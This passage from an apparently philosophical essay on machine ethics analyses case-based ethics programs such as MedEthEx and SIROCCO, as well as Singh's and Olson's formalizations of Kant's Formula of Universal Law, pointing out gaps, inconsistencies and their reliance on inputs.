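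McLaren tested this idea by comparing SIROCCO with a version of itself that lacked the links between principles and facts. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new case. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases. This is good evidence that experts' past decisions contain information about their principles that the wording leaves out. But SIROCCO, like Truth-Teller, does not decide what anyone should do, so the user still has to compare the cases and reach a verdict.

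### Learning a principle from verdicts

The Andersons' programs do reach verdicts. One of them, W.D., uses Ross's seven duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross thought people should use intuition when these duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing, so they looked for a procedure that would settle conflicts as expert ethicists do.

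They used inductive logic programming, in which a program receives true and false examples of a relation and searches for logical rules that fit all the true ones and none of the false ones. Here the relation is "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another. Dyoub and colleagues report that W.D. learned this relation, and so did MedEthEx, the medical program that learned a principle about patients who refuse treatment. A later system, GenEth, used the same kind of learning to find principles for autonomous systems in several domains.

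MedEthEx learned from four refusals. The scores below are for respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
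| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because depression has led him to accept being an outcast | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

For each pair of actions, the program subtracts one set of scores from the other. In the antibiotic case, accepting leads by 2 − (−1) = 3 on autonomy and trails by 4 on each of the other duties. The program learned that an action is preferable if it meets any one of these conditions:

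1. It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
2. It trails by at most 1 on autonomy, 1 on avoiding harm and 3 on doing good.
3. It leads by at least 1 on avoiding harm and trails by at most 2 on autonomy.
4. It leads by at least 3 on doing good and trails by at most 2 on autonomy.

Accepting the refusal meets the first condition. Trying again scores 3 lower on autonomy, so it meets none of the conditions. The program therefore advises the doctor to accept the refusal, even though the patient will probably die.

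Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum, but no weights would fit the four cases. If *a*, *h* and *g* are the weights for autonomy, harm and good, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* > *a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if respecting autonomy counts in an action's favour at all. Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because they thought weights could not capture how the duties interact.

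The principle's success with the 14 sets of scores that the program was not taught is less impressive than it sounds, because simple inferences settle 12 of them. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do less harm. In the other two, the refusal is not fully autonomous and makes no difference to the patient's quality of life, but it will cause some harm in one case and severe harm in the other.

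The program's answer in both cases is that the doctor should try again, but the four examples do not require this answer. Suppose we score the harm and the lost benefit from 0 to 2 each, and doctors should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous only if the two scores add up to at least 2. This rule also gives the right answer in all four examples. But if the harm is 1 and the lost benefit is 0, the doctor should accept the refusal under this rule and try again under the program's principle.

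Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of conditions would cover the cases, and say that their software favors those that restrict the fewest duties. So decided cases, like the text of a theory, can leave open which program to write. An ethicist could settle the matter here by deciding two more cases, but a larger domain would leave many more such questions to settle.

The learned conditions are also unreliable outside the 18 sets of scores. If two actions have identical scores, each meets the second condition against the other, so each supersedes the other. Anderson and colleagues call the region this condition covers "somewhat speculative" and expect new cases to correct it.

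### Who chooses the features and the scores

A one-point change in a score can reverse MedEthEx's advice. Anderson and colleagues say that a fully autonomous decision must, among other things, be sufficiently free from outside pressure. Suppose a second doctor thinks that the man who refused the antibiotic was under pressure from his congregation. The autonomy score for accepting his refusal drops from +2 to +1, so its lead falls to 2 and it no longer meets any of the conditions. Trying again now trails by 2 on autonomy and leads by 4 on avoiding harm, so it meets the third condition and becomes the program's advice.

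Doctors using MedEthEx answer a series of questions that help them choose the scores. This should make the scores more consistent, but whoever wrote the questions had to decide what counts as pressure. Much of the moral judgment in this case is in deciding whether the refusal was fully autonomous, and the program starts work only after that decision.

MedEthEx's answers also depend on which features it scores, and all of its scores for harm and benefit concern the patient. Suppose the man's infection is contagious and he shares a ward with people whose immune systems are weak. An ethicist would see at once that this matters, but the scores stay the same, so the program still recommends that the doctor accept the refusal and end the discussion. The program also leaves out justice, one of the four duties in the theory of biomedical ethics it uses. The Andersons' test for missing features could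 help later patients, but only after an ethicist had noticed the problem.

Designers may also choose features because they are easy to encode. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* lists casuistry among the practical approaches available in clinical ethics. The system's designers chose the four-duty theory instead, because its factors are common to many types of case and easy to convert into machine-readable values. This is sensible engineering, but a casuist would worry that the right decision in a hard case often depends on details that other cases lack.

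Casuists can reply that applying a principle also involves choosing which features matter. McLaren's view of principles supports a stronger reply. If a principle like "put public safety first" gets much of its meaning from the cases where people have applied it, then those cases are the best available evidence of what it means, and programmers who start from the words alone have to guess. Working from decided cases therefore doesn't replace the principle with something cruder.

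This is convincing for a professional code, because the people who apply the code have the authority to interpret it. It is much less convincing for a theory like hedonistic act utilitarianism. If a panel of utilitarians ruled that the robot should put on the concert, but the garden would have produced more pleasure, the panel would be wrong, because its ruling would not change what "the greatest net pleasure" means.

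### Whether experts' verdicts are good data

Anderson and colleagues took the right answers for MedEthEx from the bioethicists' published discussion and from the judgments of their project's own ethicist. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as training data. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation affect people's moral intuitions. They also cite evidence that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. But they admit in a footnote that this evidence is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. An ethicist who believes eating meat is wrong may be right even if they eat it.

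Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons' approach cannot protect autonomy when many people would benefit from violating it. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit by one unit each, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

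This objection assumes that the program adds up scores, which MedEthEx does not do. If the false testimony scores −2 for autonomy and telling the truth scores +2, telling the truth leads by 4, which meets the first condition however many shareholders there are. The learned principle therefore protects the manager completely. If anything, it is too rigid, since it would forbid seriously violating one person's autonomy even if that were the only way to save 10,000 lives.

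The more serious problem is that experts can agree and be wrong. Anderson and Anderson defend the idea of moral consensus by pointing out that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, although they once did not. But a program trained on respectable opinion in a slave-owning society would have learned to defend slavery, and it would have done well on any test based on the same opinion.

Anderson and Anderson could reply that a program has to learn from somebody, and that current experts are better teachers than most. They also want to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. For example, if ethicists disagreed about whether the robot should tell Ben about the heart tablets, the robot could not avoid the issue by saying nothing, because Ada asked it to say nothing. The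 firm could refuse to sell a robot that might face this choice, but then it probably couldn't sell any robot that monitors health.

### Conflicting and outdated precedents

Precedents can also conflict. Suppose another expert says the doctor should try again with the patient who refused medicine because of false rumours. MedEthEx would then have to learn from the same scores both that accepting the refusal is preferable to trying again and that it isn't. No set of rules can fit both examples. The designers would have to find a difference between the cases, add a feature or leave out one of the experts.

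Programs that retrieve cases cope better with conflicting precedents, because they can show the user both. Truth-Teller even generates arguments for both sides. But a robot that has to act must choose between them. Courts have rules for such conflicts, for instance that a higher court's decision overrides a lower court's. A positivist casuist can program such rules if the institution has them, but moral philosophy has no authority whose decisions override all others.

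A precedent may also be out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code of ethics and the law have changed. The society's code prohibited engineers from competing for work on price until the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the ban violated antitrust law. A program that had learned from opinions written under the old code might still faithfully apply the ban and tell engineers that competitive bids were unethical.

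People can fix this by deleting the old opinions. But the program could not have discovered for itself that the ban was a mistake, because positivist casuistry by definition doesn't involve judging whether the rulings are right.

Jonsen and Toulmin's kind of casuistry does allow it. Medieval moralists condemned charging interest on loans, and their paradigm case was a rich man who profits from a poor neighbour's hunger. As trade grew, casuists noticed that a merchant who lent money to another merchant gave up profits he could have made himself. They came to accept payment for this loss, and the presumption against interest gradually weakened. They did this without a new moral theory, but they had to notice that lost profits mattered, even though the original paradigm didn't mention them.

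Anderson and colleagues say their method follows John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. But when a new case conflicts with the program's principle, the program can only change the principle, because its rules must fit every verdict it has been given. A person can instead keep the principle and reject the verdict, as Badger did with the trolley, but in the Andersons' method only the ethicists can do this.

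### Precedents for language models

Researchers have recently revived these ideas for large language models, which can read a case in ordinary prose. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues propose collecting cases, and people's judgments of how an AI system should respond to them, to serve as precedents. They tried parts of this process on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from an online forum. They then held six workshops with 20 legal experts to find out which features of a request affected what kind of answer was appropriate.

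One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any of the users were children and whether advertisers collected data too. A language model then wrote versions of the question that varied these facts. In the next stage, members of the public rate possible responses, from a refusal to a detailed answer, for how appropriate and how harmful they are.

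This process directly addresses the problem of missing features, because experts say what is missing before anyone relies on the precedents. But it can only vary the features that somebody mentions, and the number of cases grows quickly. The experts named five features for the game company. Three versions of each feature make 15 cases if the features are varied one at a time, but 3⁵ = 243 if they are varied in every combination, and that is for only one of the 33 questions. The combinations may matter, since it is probably worse for advertisers to collect data if the users are children.

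Caputo proposes using cases to clarify the principles that members of the public choose for an AI system. Someone who votes for "fairness", for instance, would see examples written by a language model and say which fit what they meant. Researchers would then look for people who chose different principles but agreed about the cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and thinks they help people with different values live together.

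The members of Jonsen and Toulmin's commission reached agreements of this kind. These agreements are a good basis for policy but a poor one for a program meant to carry out a theory faithfully. A Kantian and a utilitarian may agree that the care robot shouldn't read Ada's diary, the Kantian because it would wrong her and the utilitarian because it would upset her. A robot that learns only the verdict has neither reason. If Ada goes missing and the diary might show where she is, the two reasons may lead to different answers, and the robot can't use the earlier agreement to choose between them.

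Caputo has not tested the proposal, and points out that language models may mostly produce examples that clearly fit a word's meaning, when people need to see the unsettled cases.

The newest of these systems is ProEthica, which Rauch and Weber (2027) describe in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*. It uses the engineers' opinions that SIROCCO used. A language model breaks each opinion down into nine components, such as the roles, principles and actions involved, so that a user can see which components make two cases similar. In a test on 119 cases, ProEthica's structured methods found the precedents that the board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than a method that compared sections of the text.

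How good this is depends on how many cases the system lists. If it lists 10 of the other 118, random selection would find about 8% of the cited precedents, so a system that does 3 to 8 times better would find roughly 25% to 68%. That would save an ethics committee a lot of reading, but the committee would still have to search for the rest. The test also treats the board's citations as the correct answer, so it could not reveal a relevant precedent that the board had overlooked.

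Language models make one of the older limits less severe. A model given the whole story might take into account that the patient's infection is contagious, even if no designer listed contagion as a feature. But nobody can easily check why the model treated two cases as similar, whereas anyone can read MedEthEx's four conditions. ProEthica recovers some of this transparency by naming the components that match, but its designers had to choose the nine components.

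Language models do not solve the problem of authority. As Caputo notes, someone would still have to choose which decisions count as precedents and how to weigh them against each other. Engineers can leave this to NSPE, but no comparable body has the authority to decide what a care robot should tell Ben.

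## Two formal versions of one Kantian principle

Immanuel Kant would have said that Ada and Ben need no such body. On his view, any rational person can apply a single test to a moral question and reach the same answer as everybody else. Under this test, the Formula of Universal Law, you may act only on maxims that you can at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will make a false promise to get money".

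The formula names no particular acts and needs no table of values, so it looks better suited to software than most moral principles. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considered three ways a machine might apply it. The machine could check a maxim for consistency and deduce a verdict directly. It could use commonsense reasoning, in which a general rule holds unless something defeats it. Or it could treat moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs. But Powers did not work out any of them in detail, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) still described the task as an open problem.

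*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) are detailed attempts to formalize the same Kantian principle. If any moral theory determines a single program, Kant's should, so it is worth checking whether the two versions agree.

### Three places to look for a contradiction

Kant's own example is a man who borrows money with a promise to repay it that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises. Kant concludes that the man cannot will his maxim as a universal law without contradiction, but it isn't obvious what contradicts what. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings:

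- On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable if everyone does it. There would be no such thing as a promise to repay, so nobody could make a false one.
- On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with a natural purpose, or with a harmony of human purposes. Promises exist to create trust, and universal false promising would defeat that purpose.
- On the practical reading, the act no longer achieves the agent's own purpose. The man wants money, and in a world where everyone in need makes false promises, a false promise won't get him any.

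The false promise is wrong on all three readings, but the readings differ about other acts. Suppose a mother kills her baby because it cries at night and she wants to sleep. A world where all such mothers do this is horrible but conceivable, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading. There is one on the practical reading, as Singh explains, because the mother must be alive to sleep, and in that world her own mother might have killed her.

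The readings split differently on suicide. Kant argued teleologically that because self-love exists to preserve life, a law of suicide out of self-love would turn self-love against its purpose. But someone who commits suicide to escape misery would still escape it if everyone in misery did the same, so there is no contradiction on the practical reading. Korsgaard admits this, and has the same difficulty with killing for revenge.

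A programmer must therefore choose a reading, and Kant's text does not settle the choice. Korsgaard finds wording that supports all three and defends the practical reading mainly on philosophical grounds. Singh calls the debates about the formula "close to settled" among Kantians, which seems too optimistic. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the practical reading is less faithful to the text than the logical one. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, rejects the usual approach and locates the contradiction between willing a maxim as one's own and willing it as a universal law at the same time. *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) defends the three older readings against Kleingeld and four other critics.

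However, Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading, which answers the biggest question of interpretation. The differences between their versions show how much is still left to decide.

### Singh's version

Singh builds the formula from these definitions, in which a "world" is a possible way for things to be:

1. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
2. A person s wills the maxim if C → A(s), so that s does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
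3. The maxim is effective for s if G holds exactly when s wills the maxim.
4. The maxim is not universalizable if it is not effective in any world where everyone wills it.
5. If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

A maxim is well-formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal.

Singh took an existing version of a conditional logic of obligation in Isabelle, the theorem prover used to check Gewirth's argument, and added the fifth statement as an axiom. The addition is about 100 lines long.

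One application addresses the complaint that Kant's ban on lying would also ban jokes that involve saying something false. Singh defines a lie as a knowing falsehood told for a goal that requires somebody to believe it, which a joke's goal does not. The other main assumption is that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. Universal practice would therefore defeat the goal of a lie but not that of a joke. Isabelle verified proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

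### Olson's version, and why Karli may not lie to Jan

Olson leaves circumstances out. A maxim has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), which means doing φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂. In the main example, Karli wants to travel but has no money, and she is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The logic also has statements about causes, such as "Karli's false promise to Jan causes Karli to have travel money". Several rules connect causes with willing. Anyone who acts on a maxim is committed to the claim that the act causes the purpose. Anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and only someone alive can will anything.

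To turn a maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces its names with variables. The agent, and anyone else named in the purpose, becomes "everyone", while people named only in the act become "someone". Karli's maxim turns into:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

The law in this example is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its corresponding law.

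The proof that Karli's maxim is impermissible needs three background facts:

- B1: Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then goes like this:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
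2. By B3, she therefore wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills a world in which such promises do not get anyone travel money. In particular, she wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have it.
4. She also wills her own maxim, so she wills that her false promise to Jan *does* cause her to have the money.
5. Nobody can will both, so this is a contradiction, and the maxim is impermissible.

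The proof is valid, but it doesn't need the universal law. B3 is so strong that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise to Jan, so by B3 nobody believes promises, and by B2 her promise gets her nothing. The contradiction follows without assuming that everybody does the same.

People go on trusting promises even though some are false. Olson acknowledges this and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most" to the logic. If B3 required only that most people keep their promises, Karli's lie to Jan would not destroy trust by itself, and the universal law would matter again. But B1 would then have to change too, because one other person who wants travel money could not destroy trust either.

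Olson's second example does depend on universalizing. Karli considers murdering Jan, the other candidate for a job, to hold the job securely. If everyone with such a purpose did the same, someone who wanted to be hired over Karli would murder her, so murdering Jan would not get Karli a secure job.

### Where the two versions disagree

Both versions are meant to forbid false promises and violence, but they differ on some other maxims. The table uses Singh's definitions as Singh explains them in words.

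| Maxim | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money | Prohibited | Impermissible |
| When my name is John Doe, lie to get money | Not prohibited | No place for the circumstance |
| Never help anyone, in order to have leisure time | Not prohibited without a further fact | Impermissible |
| Hum, so that the sun will rise | Not prohibited | Impermissible |

The John Doe maxim is Singh's own example of a problem that Kantians call tailoring. If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie. Everyone else would still tell the truth, so people would still trust each other and John Doe would get his money. The maxim therefore passes, although it is obviously an excuse for lying. We could reply that a person's name is not morally relevant, but then somebody has to say which circumstances are relevant. Singh accepts this as a limitation and leaves it to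 future work.

The code is less clear about this example than the discussion suggests. In the code, a circumstance is true or false of a whole world, not of individual people. So if "my name is John Doe" goes in the slot for circumstances, then in any world where it holds, universalizing the maxim makes everyone lie, and the maxim fails. But acts can vary from person to person, so if a user puts the condition in the slot for the act, as in "lie if your name is John Doe", only the John Does lie and the maxim passes. Kant's formula has no slots, so the user has to decide where the condition goes.

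Olson agreed that context matters in moral reasoning but left circumstances out to prevent agents from tailoring their maxims. This blocks the simplest excuses, and turning names into variables blocks a few more. But an agent can put the same detail into the purpose. Suppose a man murders a rival to become the first John Doe to hold a certain job. The universal law then covers only people with that ambition. Unless someone else shares it and has him as a rival, nobody murders him under that law, so no contradiction follows.

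Leaving circumstances out of a maxim also causes a problem. If a house is on fire, a passer-by may break down the door to get in. If her maxim doesn't mention the fire, it is to break down doors in order to get into houses, which sounds like a burglar's maxim. She could mention the fire in her purpose, but then she would use the same device as the murderer.

Refusing to help people is one of Kant's own examples. In Olson's version, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody can survive without ever receiving help, for instance as a baby. Karli therefore wills a world in which she isn't alive, although she must be alive to will anything.

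Unlike the contradiction about promises, this one involves something that every agent needs, rather than the purpose in Karli's maxim, which was leisure. Kantians call it a contradiction in the will, and the one about promises a contradiction in conception. A contradiction in conception gives Karli a perfect duty, so she must never make false promises to get money. A contradiction in the will gives her only an imperfect duty, so she must help somebody at some point but may spend this Sunday on the sofa.

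Under Singh's definitions, only the maxim's own goal matters. Karli's goal is leisure, and it is not clear why Karli would have less of it if nobody helped anybody. A programmer could add the fact that dead people have no leisure, and the maxim would then fail, but the verdict would be the same plain prohibition that applies to false promises. A robot using these definitions couldn't distinguish duties that allow it some choice from duties that don't. Olson's treatment is better here, though not quite right either. In the theorem about helping, Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure time*, which is not the motive Kant had in mind.

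### Goals that would come about anyway

Singh calls a maxim "effective" if its goal holds when the agent wills the maxim and fails when she doesn't. Suppose Ada gives money to a poor family so that they can eat, and her neighbours would feed them if she didn't. The family eats whether or not Ada wills her maxim, so the maxim fails the second condition and isn't effective. It seems that charity might therefore be prohibited.

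That would be a bad result on the practical reading. Korsgaard discusses the old objection that nobody can universalize helping the poor, because if everyone did it there would be no poor people left to help. She answers that the helper wants to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose better. Nothing thwarts the helper's will, so there is no contradiction.

The second half of the definition never affects the result, because Singh tests a maxim's effectiveness only in worlds where everyone, including Ada, wills it. In those worlds, "the goal holds exactly when Ada wills the maxim" reduces to "the goal holds". The axiom therefore does not prohibit charity, but it does not prohibit any other maxim with a goal that nothing can prevent either. If Ada lies to Ben every night so that the sun will rise, the axiom does not prohibit the lie, because the sun will rise even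 if everybody does the same.

Singh's version doesn't connect the act to the goal. Olson criticizes it for failing to express that effectiveness is about causes, and requires the agent to will that her act causes her purpose. This deals with Ada's lie, but it also rules out harmless acts. Suppose Ada hums so that the sun will rise, and the background facts include that humming doesn't cause sunrises. By acting on her maxim, she wills that it does, which contradicts those facts. Her humming is therefore impermissible, though a Kantian would more likely call it foolish than wrong.

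Olson's definition of obligation makes the problem worse, because it counts an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Keeping quiet doesn't cause sunrises either, so it is also impermissible for Ada to keep quiet so that the sun will rise. She is therefore obliged both to hum and not to hum for this purpose.

Singh and Olson both started from the idea that an immoral act stops working when everyone does it, so these results don't reflect a disagreement about Kant. One expressed "working" as a match between willing and the goal and the other as causation, but neither formula quite captures what the words meant.

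### A condition that was not in the literature

While developing the axiom, Singh found that it was inconsistent if it applied to every maxim. The inconsistency came from maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The axiom therefore covers only well-formed maxims. Singh reports that the literature on Kant does not discuss this condition, and suggests a philosophical explanation for it, which is that a maxim is supposed to guide action and nobody can use the breakfast maxim to decide what to do.

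Formalists hope for results like this. A reader of Kant could easily miss that the formula needs such a restriction, but a program that searches for contradictions will reveal the need. Singh added the condition because the logic required it and then found a Kantian reason for it, so the axiom isn't simply Kant's formula in another notation.

The condition also went wrong on its way into symbols. Singh defines a maxim as well-formed for an agent s if this holds at every world:

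¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

In ordinary propositional logic, "if C then G" is false only where C is true and G is false. The formula therefore requires that, in every world, the circumstances hold, the goal fails and the agent doesn't do the act. This is much stronger than the explanation in words. If the agent never does the act although the circumstances always hold, she doesn't will the maxim in any world. So there is no world where everyone wills it, and it trivially counts as "not universalizable". Read literally, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim and has no bearing on any other.

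Singh's printed results fit this diagnosis. To show that the axiom adds something to the underlying logic, Singh used a program that searches for counterexamples. It found one with a single world, where the circumstances hold, the agent doesn't act and the goal fails. The proof that lying is prohibited doesn't use the assumption that the maxim is a lie or the assumption about trust. Its steps rely on the maxim being well-formed and the circumstances holding, so the same steps would prohibit a well-formed maxim of giving soup to the hungry.

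They would also prohibit jokes, which Singh next proves permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions about jokes contradict the axiom, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The mistake is easy to repair. The condition should probably be that the circumstances do not *guarantee* the goal or the act, so that each of them fails in at least one world where the circumstances hold. The argument about trust would then work as intended, though someone would have to check again that the axiom is consistent. Isabelle accepted the original version because each proof does follow from what Singh wrote.

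### Testing whether a version is faithful

Singh also tried to make faithfulness measurable by writing eight tests based on the philosophical literature and moral intuition. The first two check whether a formal version adds anything to the underlying logic and whether an obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone. Two more check that obligations never contradict each other and that an obligation to do two things together amounts to an obligation to do each. Another checks whether the version evaluates maxims and not just acts. The other three check whether it can prohibit acts that not everyone can perform at once, acts that depend on a convention (such as false promising), and natural acts (such as killing).

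For comparison, Singh tested the plain logic without a Kantian axiom and a partial formalization of Kant that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Kroy's central idea, as Singh describes it, is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson thinks Kroy formalized something closer to the Golden Rule, the rule against doing to others what you don't want them to do to you. Singh's version passed all eight tests, Kroy's passed the first two, and the plain logic passed none.

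Explicit tests are useful because other people can argue about them, but the scores are weak evidence that Singh's version is faithful to Kant. Singh wrote the tests and checked the formalization against them while developing it. This is normal practice in software engineering, but it doesn't show that the tests capture Kant's principle. The comparison also isn't very demanding. The plain logic was bound to fail the test of whether the formula adds anything to it. The two consistency tests overlap too, because Singh proves that any version that passes the one about doing two things together must also pass the one about contradictory obligations.

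A more serious problem is that the tests check whether a version can prohibit things, but none requires it to permit anything. An axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim, as the printed one does, could therefore do very well. Even one test requiring the axiom to permit giving soup to the hungry might have exposed the mistake.

Some of the tests do reveal faults in a version they weren't written for. For example, Olson's logic would fail the test that obligations never contradict each other, because of Ada's humming. Cases that no designer chose would be better still. Kant illustrated the formula with four examples: suicide, false promises, neglecting one's talents and refusing to help others. A version based on the practical reading would have trouble with suicide, as Korsgaard acknowledges. That result would count against the reading as well as the program, but it would matter to anyone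 asking whether a program is faithful to *Kant*.

### Versions that do not claim to be Kant's

Lindner and Bentzen formalized Kant's second formulation, which tells people never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. They did try their version on Kant's four examples, but they are much more modest about what they achieved. They say they wanted to show that their interpretation could be useful in machine ethics, not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant.

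Lindner and Bentzen's program takes a description of what an act causes, what its goals are and whom it affects. It treats a person as an end if at least one goal affects that person positively and no goal affects them negatively. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. This rule forbids the false promise, since the borrower's goal of keeping the money affects the lender negatively. It also forbids suicide, because a dead person cannot benefit from the goal. It permits refusing to help, so Lindner and Bentzen added a further principle that, among permissible acts, one should choose an act whose goals benefit the most people. They could not handle the case of neglected talents, because laziness and hard work both benefit the person who chooses them, and they were not sure what Kant thought was missing from a lazy life.

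They also offer two definitions of "means". Under the first, a person is a means if something that affects her helps to bring about a goal. Under the second, she is a means if any direct consequence of the act affects her. The difference matters when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The death of the one person doesn't help to save the five, so the first definition permits diverting the trolley. The second forbids it, because the act affects that person and its goals don't include her. Lindner and Bentzen consider the framework's ability to express both definitions a feature, and leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

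With this attitude, no one can accuse them of passing off their own decisions as Kant's. Diekmann (2023) goes further in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, an introduction to Isabelle that uses Kant as its example. His version of the categorical imperative considers only the measurable results of an act, and he says that it partly contradicts Kant, who cared about the will behind the act. Such versions may be useful, but a firm that wanted to build a Kantian robot could not cite them as evidence that it had done so.

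Singh quotes Lindner and Bentzen's disclaimer to contrast it with the aim of formalizing Kant as faithfully as possible. This stronger claim gives critics more to object to, but also a standard for judging the work. If Singh hadn't claimed to follow the practical reading, the problem with unpreventable goals would be odd but not an error.

### The formalists' reply

A formalist can accept all these differences and deny that they count against formalization. Kantians disagree about what the contradiction consists in and how to state a maxim, and did so long before anyone put the formula into a theorem prover. On this view, "the Formula of Universal Law" names a family of theories, and each formal version is faithful to a different member, so there is no reason to expect the same verdicts from all of them. Utilitarians can likewise disagree about whether animals count, and that is no reason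 to think Bentham's theory, which includes them, is impossible to program.

The faults in B3 and in the definition of "well-formed" also support the formalists' case, because they would have been harder to find in prose. If a philosopher had written that people trust promises only when nobody breaks them, most readers would have taken it as loose wording and not noticed the fault.

This reply is strong where the versions differ over something Kantians dispute, such as whether circumstances belong in a maxim, but it doesn't cover the other cases. No school of Kantians holds that one lie destroys all trust, or that Ada has both a duty to hum and a duty to keep quiet. Those are mistakes, and as with the smart home's lights, people can correct them only because they already have some idea of the right answer. Singh and Olson got that idea from philosophers' prose, and anyone who repairs their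 versions will have to consult the same books.

The corrections would still leave two different programs. Even if B3 referred to most people, "well-formed" meant what Singh intended, and both versions had the same account of causes and of imperfect duties, only one version would have a place for circumstances. That version lets a liar mention his name, while in the other, the woman who breaks down the door can mention the fire only by using the same trick as the murderer. Someone who accepts Kant's formula and the practical reading of it could reasonably choose either version.

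## How inputs and descriptions decide the verdict

Whichever version a firm chose, the program's verdicts would still depend on the information people gave it. Programmers call this problem "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a program that correctly processes bad inputs will still produce bad outputs. The idea is older than the electronic computer. According to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?*, members of Parliament twice asked Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of a mechanical calculator, whether it would give right answers if somebody entered wrong figures, and he could not see how anyone could be so confused. The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper of November 1957, in which an army programmer, William Mellin, explained that a computer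 could not correct its programmer's mistakes because it "can't think for itself".

Proofs have the same weakness. A valid derivation guarantees a true conclusion only if all its premises are true, and a theorem prover checks the steps, not the premises. If a proof relies on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The conclusion may still be true if a premise is false, but the proof then gives us no reason to believe it.

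A moral program needs facts and estimates about the case, such as Ada's pulse or the chance that she is having a heart attack. It also needs background facts, for example that people slip on wet floors, and descriptions of the acts it evaluates. These inputs can go wrong in different ways, which are easiest to see if we keep the program fixed and change only the inputs.

### Facts and estimates

Suppose Ada has chest pain and the care robot must decide whether to call an ambulance. Its designers count the disturbance of a call as a loss of 20 units and an untreated heart attack as a loss of 1,000, and they assume an ambulance would arrive in time. If p is the probability of a heart attack, the robot should call when 1000p > 20, which means when p is above 2%.

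Suppose the medical evidence supports an estimate of 5%. If a loose sensor leads the robot to estimate 1%, it will leave Ada without help. An estimate of 50% would be much less accurate, but the robot would still call the ambulance. An error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, so designers can look for dangerous errors by varying each estimate and checking whether the verdict changes.

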